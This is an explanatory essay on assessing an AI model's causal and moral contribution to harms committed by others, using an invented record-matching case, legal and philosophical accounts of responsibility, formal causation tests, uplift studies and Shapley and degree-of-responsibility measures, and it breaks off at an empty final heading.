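# Judging how much a general-purpose AI model contributed to a harm done by others

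## What is being judged, and the terms needed

A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is built for many kinds of task. People use these models to write software, translate, summarise documents and sort records, and some of that work is used in projects that injure people. In those cases the model has done a small part of the work, usually early on, and people have done the rest. Judging how much the model contributed means asking whether its part was a cause of the harm, how large that part was, what people later chose to do with it, and what anyone could have known at the time. Lawyers and philosophers worked on these questions for human helpers, such as gunsmiths and getaway drivers, long before anyone applied them to software.

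An invented case, the record-matching example, illustrates the questions. A software contractor asks a general-purpose model for code that compares two lists of people and finds the entries that refer to the same person, even where the spelling differs or a clerk has swapped the day and month of a birth date. Hospitals and banks routinely need such code, and the model writes it well. The contractor describes the format of the lists but not whose names are on them. It then builds the code into a product, which it sells to a state security agency. The agency uses the product to match the signatories of a banned petition against the national register of addresses and finds the homes of several hundred dissidents. An officer orders arrests, and guards at a detention centre beat the people the police bring in.

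The company that made the model is the developer. The contractor is the integrator, the company that builds a model (or here, the model's output) into a product. The agency is the deployer, which puts the product to use. The principal wrongdoer is whoever commits the harmful act, which means the guards in the case of the beatings and the officer in the case of the arrests. By the time of the arrests, the model may not have been used on the project for a year. The facts of a real event, such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, are rarely this settled.

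### Four senses of "responsible"

Two people can agree on every fact in the example and still disagree about whether the model is responsible for the beatings, because "responsible" has several meanings. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because of his role. He lost the ship and always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, meaning that they caused the loss. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to control them, and the courts found him responsible in the sense of liable. Hart adds that the captain is morally responsible for the deaths.

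*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this scheme to AI. It omits capacity, which it assumes the people concerned have, and treats moral responsibility as a separate sense. That leaves four senses: causal, role, legal liability and moral.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, even if it is not the only or main one. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position; on this account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. Only a legal person can be legally liable, and no legal system treats an AI as one. A crime usually requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The civil wrong of negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope.

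Moral responsibility has two grades, attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who caused it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is also accountable for it, and so can fairly be resented and blamed, if she fell short of a moral duty or of the ordinary care people owe one another.

Applied to the record-matching example, the four senses give different answers for the same party:

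| Sense | The model | The contractor | The guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Probably yes: the agency found the addresses with its code | Probably yes: it sold the product | Yes |
| Role | A task only, to write working code | Legal duties, and perhaps a moral duty to check its customer | A duty to keep prisoners safe |
| Legal liability | None | Depends on what it knew and on the law of assistance | Yes, for assault |
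| Moral | Disputed | Depends on what it could foresee | Yes |

A newspaper that ran the headline "AI responsible for beatings" might be right by the first row and would be wrong by the third.

The senses are connected. Porter and colleagues hold that being a cause is necessary for liability and moral attributability, but far from sufficient. People forget that it isn't sufficient. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England has advised patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because readers take it to imply blame. Under the four-way scheme that worry is excessive, because accepting that the model's code was a cause of the beatings leaves almost everything else open to dispute.

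Porter and colleagues leave secondary liability, the criminal law of helping someone else commit an offence, out of their scheme, though they remark that it suits AI cases particularly well. The omission matters in cases like this one because the contractor's legal position is mostly a question of secondary liability.

Confusing the senses can be unjust in two ways. Too much blame may fall on the nearest human, whom lawyers call a "liability sink". After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. In the record-matching example, that person might be a junior analyst at the agency who clicked "confirm" on each match. Or a company may blame the machine to avoid responsibility. A contractor who protests that the AI wrote the code is telling the truth about cause, but that doesn't answer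 the question of the contractor's duty.

### What it means to hold a model responsible

The table's "disputed" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that the model's work contributed to the harm and can be judged as good or bad conduct. The standard could be what a careful programmer would have done with the same request and information. That programmer might have written the code, or might have first asked what the lists were for. The stronger claim is that the model itself deserves blame.

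Philosophers call the kind of desert at issue "basic desert". *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) uses Derk Pereboom's definition, on which an agent deserves blame just because she did the act while understanding its moral status, and not because blaming her would do some good. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible in this way, and most of the literature agrees, though for different reasons.

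Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, ties moral responsibility to punishment. To hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. We can imagine docking a robot's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. Sparrow says none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that such a machine will ever exist but doesn't rule it out. If one did exist, it would be a moral person, and we would have obligations to it as well as it to us.

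Porter and colleagues instead argue from choice, saying that AI systems are not moral agents because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues likewise say that an AI system can be causally responsible but not morally answerable. They were thinking of cars and medical devices, and they set aside general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, except to note that engineers may use them to write code.

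The argument from choice fits models of that sort less well. A general-purpose model declines some requests and asks questions about others, so in a functional sense it had alternatives when it received the contractor's request. Whether that amounts to choosing is an unsettled philosophical question. But the alternatives are enough to support the weaker claim, because an assessor can compare the actual output with them.

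Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers shows that we can judge conduct without blaming the person who acted. A child with a rifle makes real decisions and may do terrible things, but a young child does not understand the moral dimensions of the act well enough for punishment to be appropriate.

Most of the tests for a contribution to harm need only the weaker claim. We can ask whether the code was a cause, how large its share was, and whether the officer's later decision weakens the link, just as we could for a faulty bolt. Asking what a reasonable agent in the model's position would have realised requires a standard of conduct, but it doesn't require the model to have an inner life. The developer or the contractor can also be liable without the model being blameworthy.

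The difference matters for complicity, which is responsibility for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. The weaker claim is enough to say that the model gave help it should have withheld, but calling the model an accomplice who deserves to suffer for helping requires the stronger claim.

### Four states of mind

Criminal law grades blame by a person's state of mind. The usual reference in the United States is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that defines four levels of culpability. Here is each level applied to the contractor and the beatings.

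- Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object. The contractor sells the product because it wants the dissidents beaten.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain. The contractor wants only the fee, but the agency has described what its guards do to everyone they detain.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The contractor has read reports of beatings in the agency's cells, thinks its product may well lead to more, and sells anyway.
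- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk and is not, and the failure to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care. The contractor never looks up the agency, whose record anyone could have found in ten minutes.

Proof of a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no level, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. The word "gross" in the last definition also makes criminal negligence harder to prove than ordinary civil negligence. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* is a state law that uses the same four terms.

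The Code applies these levels to each element of an offence separately, which matters in long chains. The contractor wrote and sold the software on purpose. It may have known that the buyer was a security agency, been reckless about the arrests and been negligent about the beatings. To ask whether it acted knowingly, we therefore have to specify what it is supposed to have known. The same applies to the model, if a model can know anything.

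### Too few people to answer, or too many

Several parties in the example could be responsible, but a well-known argument holds that with learning machines there may be no one we can justly hold responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must have known the particular facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual establishes who had control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

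Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning in use can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The lift had changed its own parameters in response to the building's traffic, and its manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this behaviour. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be held responsible for the loss. Matthias also thinks society cannot do without such machines, so he expects this responsibility gap to widen.

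Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of war. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, and in any case it has learned to act in ways they could not predict. Sparrow argues that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer's orders influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it, and the machine itself cannot be punished. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

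Neither argument fits the record-matching example well. The code did what everyone expected, and by Matthias's own rule, an operator who runs a machine within its specification is responsible for the results. Here, that operator is the agency. A responsibility gap could arise only at an earlier step, because nobody at the developer decided that the model should write this code for this contractor.

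Even there, Matthias seems to ask for too much. He dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's behaviour because it does not rule out error. But recklessness and negligence are about risk, and a developer that cannot predict a particular output may still know roughly how often a kind of request turns out badly. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

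Gogoshin accepts that gaps exist but denies that they are new or that they threaten anything worth protecting, and holds that the moral concern should be with the people and agendas behind the AI. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap. His argument uses Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the child's parents if he shrugged and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he took care.

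Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. They need not be at fault, and their contribution can be small. Other people's contributions don't reduce their responsibility, since each person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. In one of Kiener's cases, a car crashes because an engineer's software speeds it up in a brief gap in the fog and the owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither factor would have caused the crash alone, but both people must answer for all of it. The testers, regulators, designers and executives can be answerable too, and Kiener calls this abundance of responsible people "responsibility abundance".

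Those who think there is a gap can reply that answerability differs from blame, and that the gap is a lack of blame. Kiener responds that if people already answer to those they have harmed, defenders of the gap must explain why blame is also needed.

His obligation condition is harder to apply to the record-matching example. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system must guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. Hitting pedestrians is a normal risk of driving, but whether beatings are a normal risk of matching names depends largely on which description of the activity is justified. If the activity is cleaning up data, beatings are surely not a normal risk, and the developer's engineers do not meet the condition. If it is supplying a security agency with a means of finding people, beatings are a normal risk, and the contractor meets the condition.

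Kiener argues that an abundance of responsible parties creates a dilemma, because we lack the means to make everyone answer, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The second claim seems too strong, at least where the contributors differ as much as they do here. The guards struck the blows, the officer signed the orders, and the contractor chose its customer. Kiener also allows that it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first.

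## Whether the model's work was a cause of the harm

Legal liability and moral attributability both require causation, so neither applies if the model's code did not help to cause the beatings. The agency ran the code, the code produced addresses, and the police went to them, which suggests that the code was a cause. But suppose the contractor also employs a programmer who would have written equivalent code in the same week if the model had refused. The agency would then have found the dissidents anyway. Lawyers and computer scientists have three main tests for causation, and the answer in this case depends on which one we use.

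### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test in the law of civil wrongs.

If we set aside the programmer for now and assume the contractor had no other way to get the code, the model's code is a but-for cause of the harm. Without it, the agency could not have reliably matched the names on the petition to entries in the national register, so it would not have found these people's homes, and the guards would not have beaten them. The contractor's sale, the officer's order and the guards' blows are also but-for causes, since an outcome can have many and the test does not rank them.

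The meaning of "without it" is less obvious. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of a driver ten miles an hour over the limit who might otherwise have driven at the limit, driven more slowly, or gone to play golf. In practice, courts change only the feature in dispute. For the model, the natural comparison is a refusal, but we could also compare what it did with asking what the lists were for. The contractor might have lied and received the code anyway, in which case the model's failure to ask was not a but-for cause of the harm.

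If we put the programmer back in the example, he would have written his own code without the model's. The contractor would still have shipped the product, and the agency would still have found the same people. Since the beatings would have happened without the model's code, it is not a but-for cause. The programmer's code isn't a cause either, because he never wrote it. On this test, nobody contributed to the arrests of several hundred people by writing the code the agency used to find them.

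The programmer case is an example of pre-emption, in which one process brings about an outcome and so stops another from doing it. In the standard illustration, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and on the but-for test her throw is not a cause. The test also fails when two processes both run to completion. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, neither fire is a but-for cause. Wright and Puppe say this contradicts common sense and the courts' decisions, and that such cases are not rare.

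One way to defend the test is to describe the harm in more detail, for example as beatings that followed from a match made by this particular code. Those beatings would not have happened without the model. Wright and Puppe object that such a description already contains the answer. The same method would make a victim's hat a cause of his injury if we described the injury as one to a man in a hat. Specifying only the time of the harm is more reasonable, but it doesn't always help. In one much-discussed case, an enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen in the desert, and a second enemy, who doesn't know about the poison, empties it. The traveller dies of thirst, possibly later than the poison would have killed him.

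The philosopher David Lewis improved on this by applying the test to each step in the chain. When the agency runs the product, the programmer is busy with something else, so without the code inside the product there would be no matches. That code would not have existed without the model. Each step depends on the one before, so the model's work counts as a cause. Wright and Puppe accept that this works when the back-up drops out early, as the programmer does. It doesn't work for Suzy, because Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks. They also think anyone who reasons like this has given up the but-for test and is tracing how the harm actually came about.

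### The NESS test

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which develops an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Under this test, a condition is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set of conditions that all existed and were together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The harm might still have happened in some other way without that condition.

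For the beatings, one such set is:

- the contractor's product contained working code, which the model had written;
- the contractor sold the product to the agency;
- the agency ran it on the petition and the register;
- the officer ordered arrests at the addresses it found;
- the police took the people they arrested to a centre where guards beat detainees.

All five conditions existed and, together with ordinary background facts such as a supply of electricity, were enough to bring about the beatings. Without the code, the other four would not have been enough, because the agency would have had no addresses. The code is therefore a cause. The programmer does not change this conclusion, because his code never existed and so cannot belong to a set of actual conditions.

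The programmer's willingness to write the code did exist, however, and this creates a problem. Suppose we replace the model's code in the list with two facts: the contractor was determined to get the code, and the programmer was ready to write it if the model did not. Those facts also guarantee that the product will work. The programmer's readiness then seems to be a cause of the beatings, although nobody ever asked him to write the code.

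Halpern raises this kind of objection with an example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Drinking the poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, so Claire's act seems to pass the test even though the bullet killed Pamela. Wright answers that, besides the set guaranteeing the result, every stage of the causal process must have taken place, and poison can kill only someone who is still alive when it takes effect. Likewise, the process leading from a willing programmer to a finished product includes his writing the code, which he did not do.

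Halpern doesn't think this is enough. He says Wright never defines "sufficient", and that we could keep adding conditions, such as that Pamela had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote, without knowing where to stop. This is a fair criticism of the test as a general theory, since the test could count too many things as causes, but the model's code is a cause on either reading.

"Sufficient" also needs a meaning that fits human decisions, since no law of nature guarantees that an officer given a list of addresses will order arrests. Wright holds that information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour of that decision. The addresses meet that standard, since the officer could not have ordered these arrests without them. Whether a deliberate choice like the officer's weakens the link to earlier contributors is a separate question.

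### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl replace the word "sufficient" with equations. We choose variables to describe the situation, write down how each depends on the others, and then work out what happens when we change one of them. The programmer case needs four variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *M*: the model writes the code;
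- *P*: the programmer writes the code;
- *C*: the product contains working code;
- *B*: the guards beat the dissidents.

The equations are *P* = 1 − *M*, because the programmer writes the code only if the model doesn't; *C* = max(*M*, *P*), because either author is enough; and *B* = *C*, if we take the sale, the officer and the guards as given. In the actual case, *M* = 1, so *P* = 0, *C* = 1 and *B* = 1.

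There are several versions of the definition. The simplest is the one that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
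3. The event contains nothing superfluous. (Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.)

The variables that we hold fixed are the permitted contingency. If we hold nothing fixed, the second condition is just the but-for test.

The first condition is met because *M* = 1 and *B* = 1 both happened. If *M* is set to 0 and nothing is held fixed, *P* becomes 1 while *C* and *B* stay at 1, which is the but-for result again. But if *P* is held at its actual value of 0 when *M* is set to 0, *C* and *B* both become 0, which satisfies the second condition. The third is satisfied because *M* = 1 is a single event with no parts to remove. The model's writing the code was therefore an actual cause of the beatings.

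We hold *P* at 0 because we want to know how this harm came about, and the programmer wrote nothing in the events that led to it. He would have stepped in if the model had not written the code, but he didn't have to. Halpern treats Suzy and Billy in the same way. He adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle and holds it at 0, so that the shattering depends on Suzy. The definition also handles the programmer's readiness better than a loose reading of NESS does. If we add a variable for his readiness and set it to 0, the product still contains the model's code whatever we hold fixed, so his readiness was not a cause.

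The result would be different if the agency had also bought a second product, with code from another source, and each product had found every address. The 2015 definition lets us hold the second product only at its actual value, so we cannot suppose it was absent, and the model's code is not a cause by itself. The two pieces of code together are the cause, and each is part of it. The earlier versions let us suppose that the second product was absent, so under them each piece of code is a cause by itself. Halpern comments that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under the 2015 definition.

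A more serious difficulty is that the answer can depend on the choice of variables. Halpern discusses a railway engineer who flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip was not a cause of its arrival. But the flip was a cause if "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, because we can then hold "went left" at 0 and set the switch to the left, in which case the train does not arrive.

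The same thing can happen to the model's code. We can replace *P* with a single variable for who wrote the code, whose value is either "model" or "programmer". The product works either way, so the beatings don't depend on the model, whatever we hold fixed, and its work no longer counts as a cause.

Halpern handles the railway case by adding a rule that we may consider only situations at least as normal as what actually happened. A train that ignores its switch is not normal, so flipping the switch is not a cause. A lawyer for the developer could try the same argument. To show that the model's code was a cause, we had to imagine that the model refused and that the programmer, who was ready to do the job, wrote nothing. If that is too abnormal to consider, the code does not count as a cause.

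This is probably the best technical argument on the developer's side, but it has two flaws. Under the earlier versions of the definition, we could instead imagine that the model refused in a week when the programmer was off sick. That situation is ordinary enough, and in it the beatings depend on the model's code. (Halpern considers a similar possibility for Suzy, in which Billy simply doesn't throw.) The comparison with the railway is also inexact. The engineer only chose a route, whereas in the record-matching example the contractor chose between the model and the programmer, and the model then did the work.

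Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and he sees it as an advantage that his own definition moves the argument to the choice of variables. That choice seems fairly easy here. Halpern points out that in a case of pre-emption, something must differ depending on which cause was the real one, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body. Here, records of who wrote the code would usually show the difference, and there is no good reason to choose variables that hide that difference if the question is how these beatings came about.

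### "Someone else would have done it"

Some lawyers would still keep the but-for test. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that under looser tests, courts may find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the injury. Wright and Puppe cite *Burrage v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court insisted on but-for causation. Weigand's worry is reasonable where nobody can say what a contribution consisted of, but it has less force here because the code's place in the process is clear.

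A better defence of the developer is that the model's code was a cause of the harm, but that this does not matter, because without it the police would have arrested the same people on the same day and the guards would have injured them just as badly. Refusing would have protected no one, so if the reason for refusing such requests is to prevent harm, there was no reason to refuse this one. It is also hard to see what complaint the detainees could have about the model's conduct, since it left them no worse off.

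The law partly accepts this. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit, under which someone whose wrongful act caused an injury may escape responsibility if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway. But the limit applies only if what would otherwise have caused the injury was a "non-responsible" condition. In a fire case, a lightning strike would presumably qualify, but a second arsonist would not.

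The programmer's availability is not an excuse by itself. He would have received the same request with the same information, so if it was wrong for the model to write the code, it would normally have been wrong for him too, and he is more like the second arsonist than the lightning. If it would have been innocent for him, it was normally innocent for the model, and the developer doesn't need the defence. The judgments could differ if the programmer knew less than the model or owed different duties.

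The defence also excuses too many people. A getaway driver could say that the gang had another driver, and a clerk who typed the arrest warrants could say that the clerk at the next desk would have typed them. The defence would even excuse someone who did the harm directly, such as a guard who beat a prisoner, if his colleagues would have done it in his place. And if the programmer had written the code, he could have said that the model would otherwise have written it. Whoever did the work would be excused because somebody else was willing to do it. We don't accept this excuse from people, and it is no better when the helper is a model.

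Byrne (2021), in *MAKING Ethics*, doubts the importance of causation for a different reason. If Annie tells Ben to throw a rock at a window and he does, she causes the window to break, but Ben is the one who breaks it. Byrne thinks that what matters morally is who broke the window. On this view, there is a deep difference between injuring the detainees, as the guards did, and causing them to be injured, which is the most that the model and the contractor did. That seems right, but the distinction would apply equally to a helper whom nobody could have replaced, so it doesn't support the argument from replaceability.

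The claim that someone else would have done the work is often factually doubtful too. The programmer might have needed three months rather than a week, and some of the dissidents might have left the country by then. In that case, the model's code was a but-for cause of the harm to those people. Or the contractor might have dropped the project rather than pay three months of wages. How replaceable a model is depends on how much faster or cheaper it is than the alternative.

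### Blame for one harm and the total amount of harm

The part the model played in one set of beatings is a separate question from its marginal risk, which is how much more harm of this kind there is when the model is available than when it isn't. Researchers call the increase in what people can do with a model's help "uplift". Halpern draws a related distinction between actual causality, which concerns particular events, and type causality, which concerns general claims such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

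The answers can differ widely. Suppose security agencies would complete 100 projects like this one in a year with human programmers alone, and 104 when models are available, with models writing the code for 70 of the 104. Models then helped cause the harm in 70 projects, but they added only four projects' worth of harm.

The figure of 70 is the relevant one for blame, because a person arrested in one of those projects wants to know who contributed to her arrest, and the small change in the national total doesn't tell her that. The figure of four is more relevant to policy. A developer deciding whether its model should refuse all requests for record-matching code has to weigh the arrests this would prevent against the harm to hospitals and banks. If it counts all 70 projects as preventable, it will greatly overestimate the benefit of refusing.

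Both questions matter when we judge the developer's decision to release the model. Whether the release was reckless or negligent depends partly on how much harm the developer could have expected it to add. But a low marginal risk would not show that the model's code played no part in the beatings.

Marginal risk also depends on what we compare the model with. If a developer has two close competitors, withdrawing its model would prevent almost no harm, because customers would switch. The same is true of each competitor, but withdrawing all three models might prevent a good deal of harm. This is the same problem as the two fires. A regulator who wants to know how much risk AI adds would have to compare a world with these models to one without any of them.

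### What experiments have found about uplift in software work

Such comparisons are difficult even for ordinary programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers described tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On those figures, the contractor's programmer would have been at least as fast without a model.

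That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks and the new ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. Becker and colleagues consider these figures unreliable and think they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

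These refusals also matter for the replaceability argument, which depends on there being a programmer ready to write the code by hand. Such people may be getting harder to find. If the model had refused, the most likely substitute in 2026 would be a programmer using a different model.

The models have also changed since the first trial. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up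 of 1.8 times. The pilot measured the uplift from one model over another, which a developer needs to know before releasing a new version, but not the uplift of either over no AI.

Faster programming does not necessarily lead to more finished software or more harm. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. With AI agents, the delay moved to code review, as reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The record-matching project also has slow steps besides programming. If the agency takes a year to approve the purchase, and approval does not have to wait for finished code, a model that saves the contractor three months of programming may not make the arrests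 happen any sooner.

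## How large a share of the cause was the model's

The tests for causation determine whether something was a cause, but they do not rank causes. People who ask how much an AI contributed usually want a ranking, or even a percentage. The degree of responsibility, from computer science, and the Shapley value, from game theory, both provide numbers of this kind, but they can give very different figures for the same facts.

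### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduce their measure with an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by six votes to five, each of his six voters is decisive, because Mr G would have won if any one of them had switched. If Mr B wins 11–0, no single voter is decisive, but any one of them would have been if five others had voted for Mr G.

A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things we would have to change to make that factor decisive. If a vote is won 6–5, *k* is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. If it is won 11–0, *k* is 5 and each has degree 1/6. A factor that is not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition has degree 0.

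"Responsibility" here means only causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern leave out people's intentions and alternatives, so even a faulty bolt can have a degree of responsibility of 1. They remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

In the record-matching example, if nobody else could have supplied the code, the model's code has degree 1. So do the contractor's sale and the officer's order, since each was necessary. We therefore can't use the measure to determine which of several necessary causes was the largest, and the parties' degrees do not have to add up to 1.

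The model's code can keep its degree of 1 even if a programmer was ready to write the code himself but never did. Holding his code at its actual value, unwritten, does not count as a change. If we rule that situation out as too abnormal, we have to imagine instead that he was unavailable, which is one change, and the degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach the same two answers for Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle just before Billy's arrived.

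### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, including things the agent could not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But each believed there was a one in ten chance that his rifle was the live one, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

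Suppose the contractor tells the model only the format of the lists, and the model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that its code will be decisive in an attack on innocent people. Its degree of blame for the beatings is then 0.001. If the contractor had also mentioned the banned petition, the model might have estimated the chance at 1 in 2, and its degree of blame would have been 0.5 for the same code and the same beatings. Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be calculated from the beliefs the agent should have had, as when a doctor overlooks a well-documented side effect.

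The degree of blame differs from blame in the ordinary sense because its calculation leaves out the reasons for taking the risk. A surgeon who performs a necessary operation with a 5% risk of killing the patient has a degree of blame of 0.05 for the death, even though the surgeon has done nothing wrong. Recklessness, by contrast, requires an unjustifiable risk.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing what a group achieves among its members. We imagine the members joining one at a time and credit each with the difference they make by joining. Since that difference can depend on the order, we average it over every possible order. With *n* members, the difference someone makes by joining a particular set of *s* others has the weight *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!, which is the proportion of orders in which exactly those others join before them.

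Consider a variation on the record-matching example in which the product contains two matching modules. The model wrote one and the programmer wrote the other. Both run, and either would have found every address. There are no arrests unless the officer gives the order, and we take everyone else's actions as given. A contributor who has not yet joined counts as having refused. There are six possible orders:

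| Order of joining | Whose arrival brings about the harm |
|---|---|
| Model, programmer, officer | Officer |
| Programmer, model, officer | Officer |
| Model, officer, programmer | Officer |
| Programmer, officer, model | Officer |
| Officer, model, programmer | Model |
| Officer, programmer, model | Programmer |

The officer's Shapley value is 4/6, and the model and the programmer have 1/6 each.

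The officer's degree of responsibility is 1, because there would have been no arrests without his order. The model's module was not decisive, because the product also contained the programmer's module. It would become decisive after one change, the removal of the programmer's module, so the model's degree is 1/2. The programmer's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason.

If we now take the programmer out of the story altogether, both sets of figures change:

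| Case and measure | Officer | Model | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules, degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two modules, Shapley value | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Model's module only, degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | – |
| Model's module only, Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

### Why the measures disagree

Shapley values divide a fixed total, so one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. When the programmer leaves, the officer's share drops from 4/6 to 1/2, although he gave the same order with the same result. The share is therefore hard to accept as a measure of what he has to answer for, which surely does not depend on how many programmers the contractor used. His degree of responsibility stays at 1. But degrees of responsibility do not help to split a bill for compensation, because the shares have to add up to the whole bill and both parties here have a degree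 of 1.

The Shapley value also depends on the size of the group. A voter who decides an election 1–0 has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in an election decided 100–99. Chockler and Halpern concede that a voter in the larger election may feel her responsibility is more diffuse, and they suggest using the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases. If we divide the result among the winning voters, each gets 1 in the small election and 1/100 in the large one.

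Neither measure deals well with contributions of different sizes. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumping 100 pounds. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. They say each person has degree 1/2 and propose weights to give the first a larger share. This seems to be a slip, because the porch would have survived if either load had been missing. Each person therefore has degree 1, and the weights leave both at 1 because nothing else has to change. The weights do work if the porch can bear only 99 pounds, giving 0.9 and 0.1. Weighting the model's contribution by its lines of code would make no difference where every part of the product was necessary, as both loads were in the 999-pound case.

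The model's figure also falls on both measures when other suppliers do the same work. If the product contained ten modules from ten suppliers, and any one would be enough, each supplier would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley value of 1/110. A contractor could reduce every supplier's figure by ordering spare modules. This is the replaceability argument again in numerical form, and it should not excuse anyone here either. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

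### Measuring shares within AI systems

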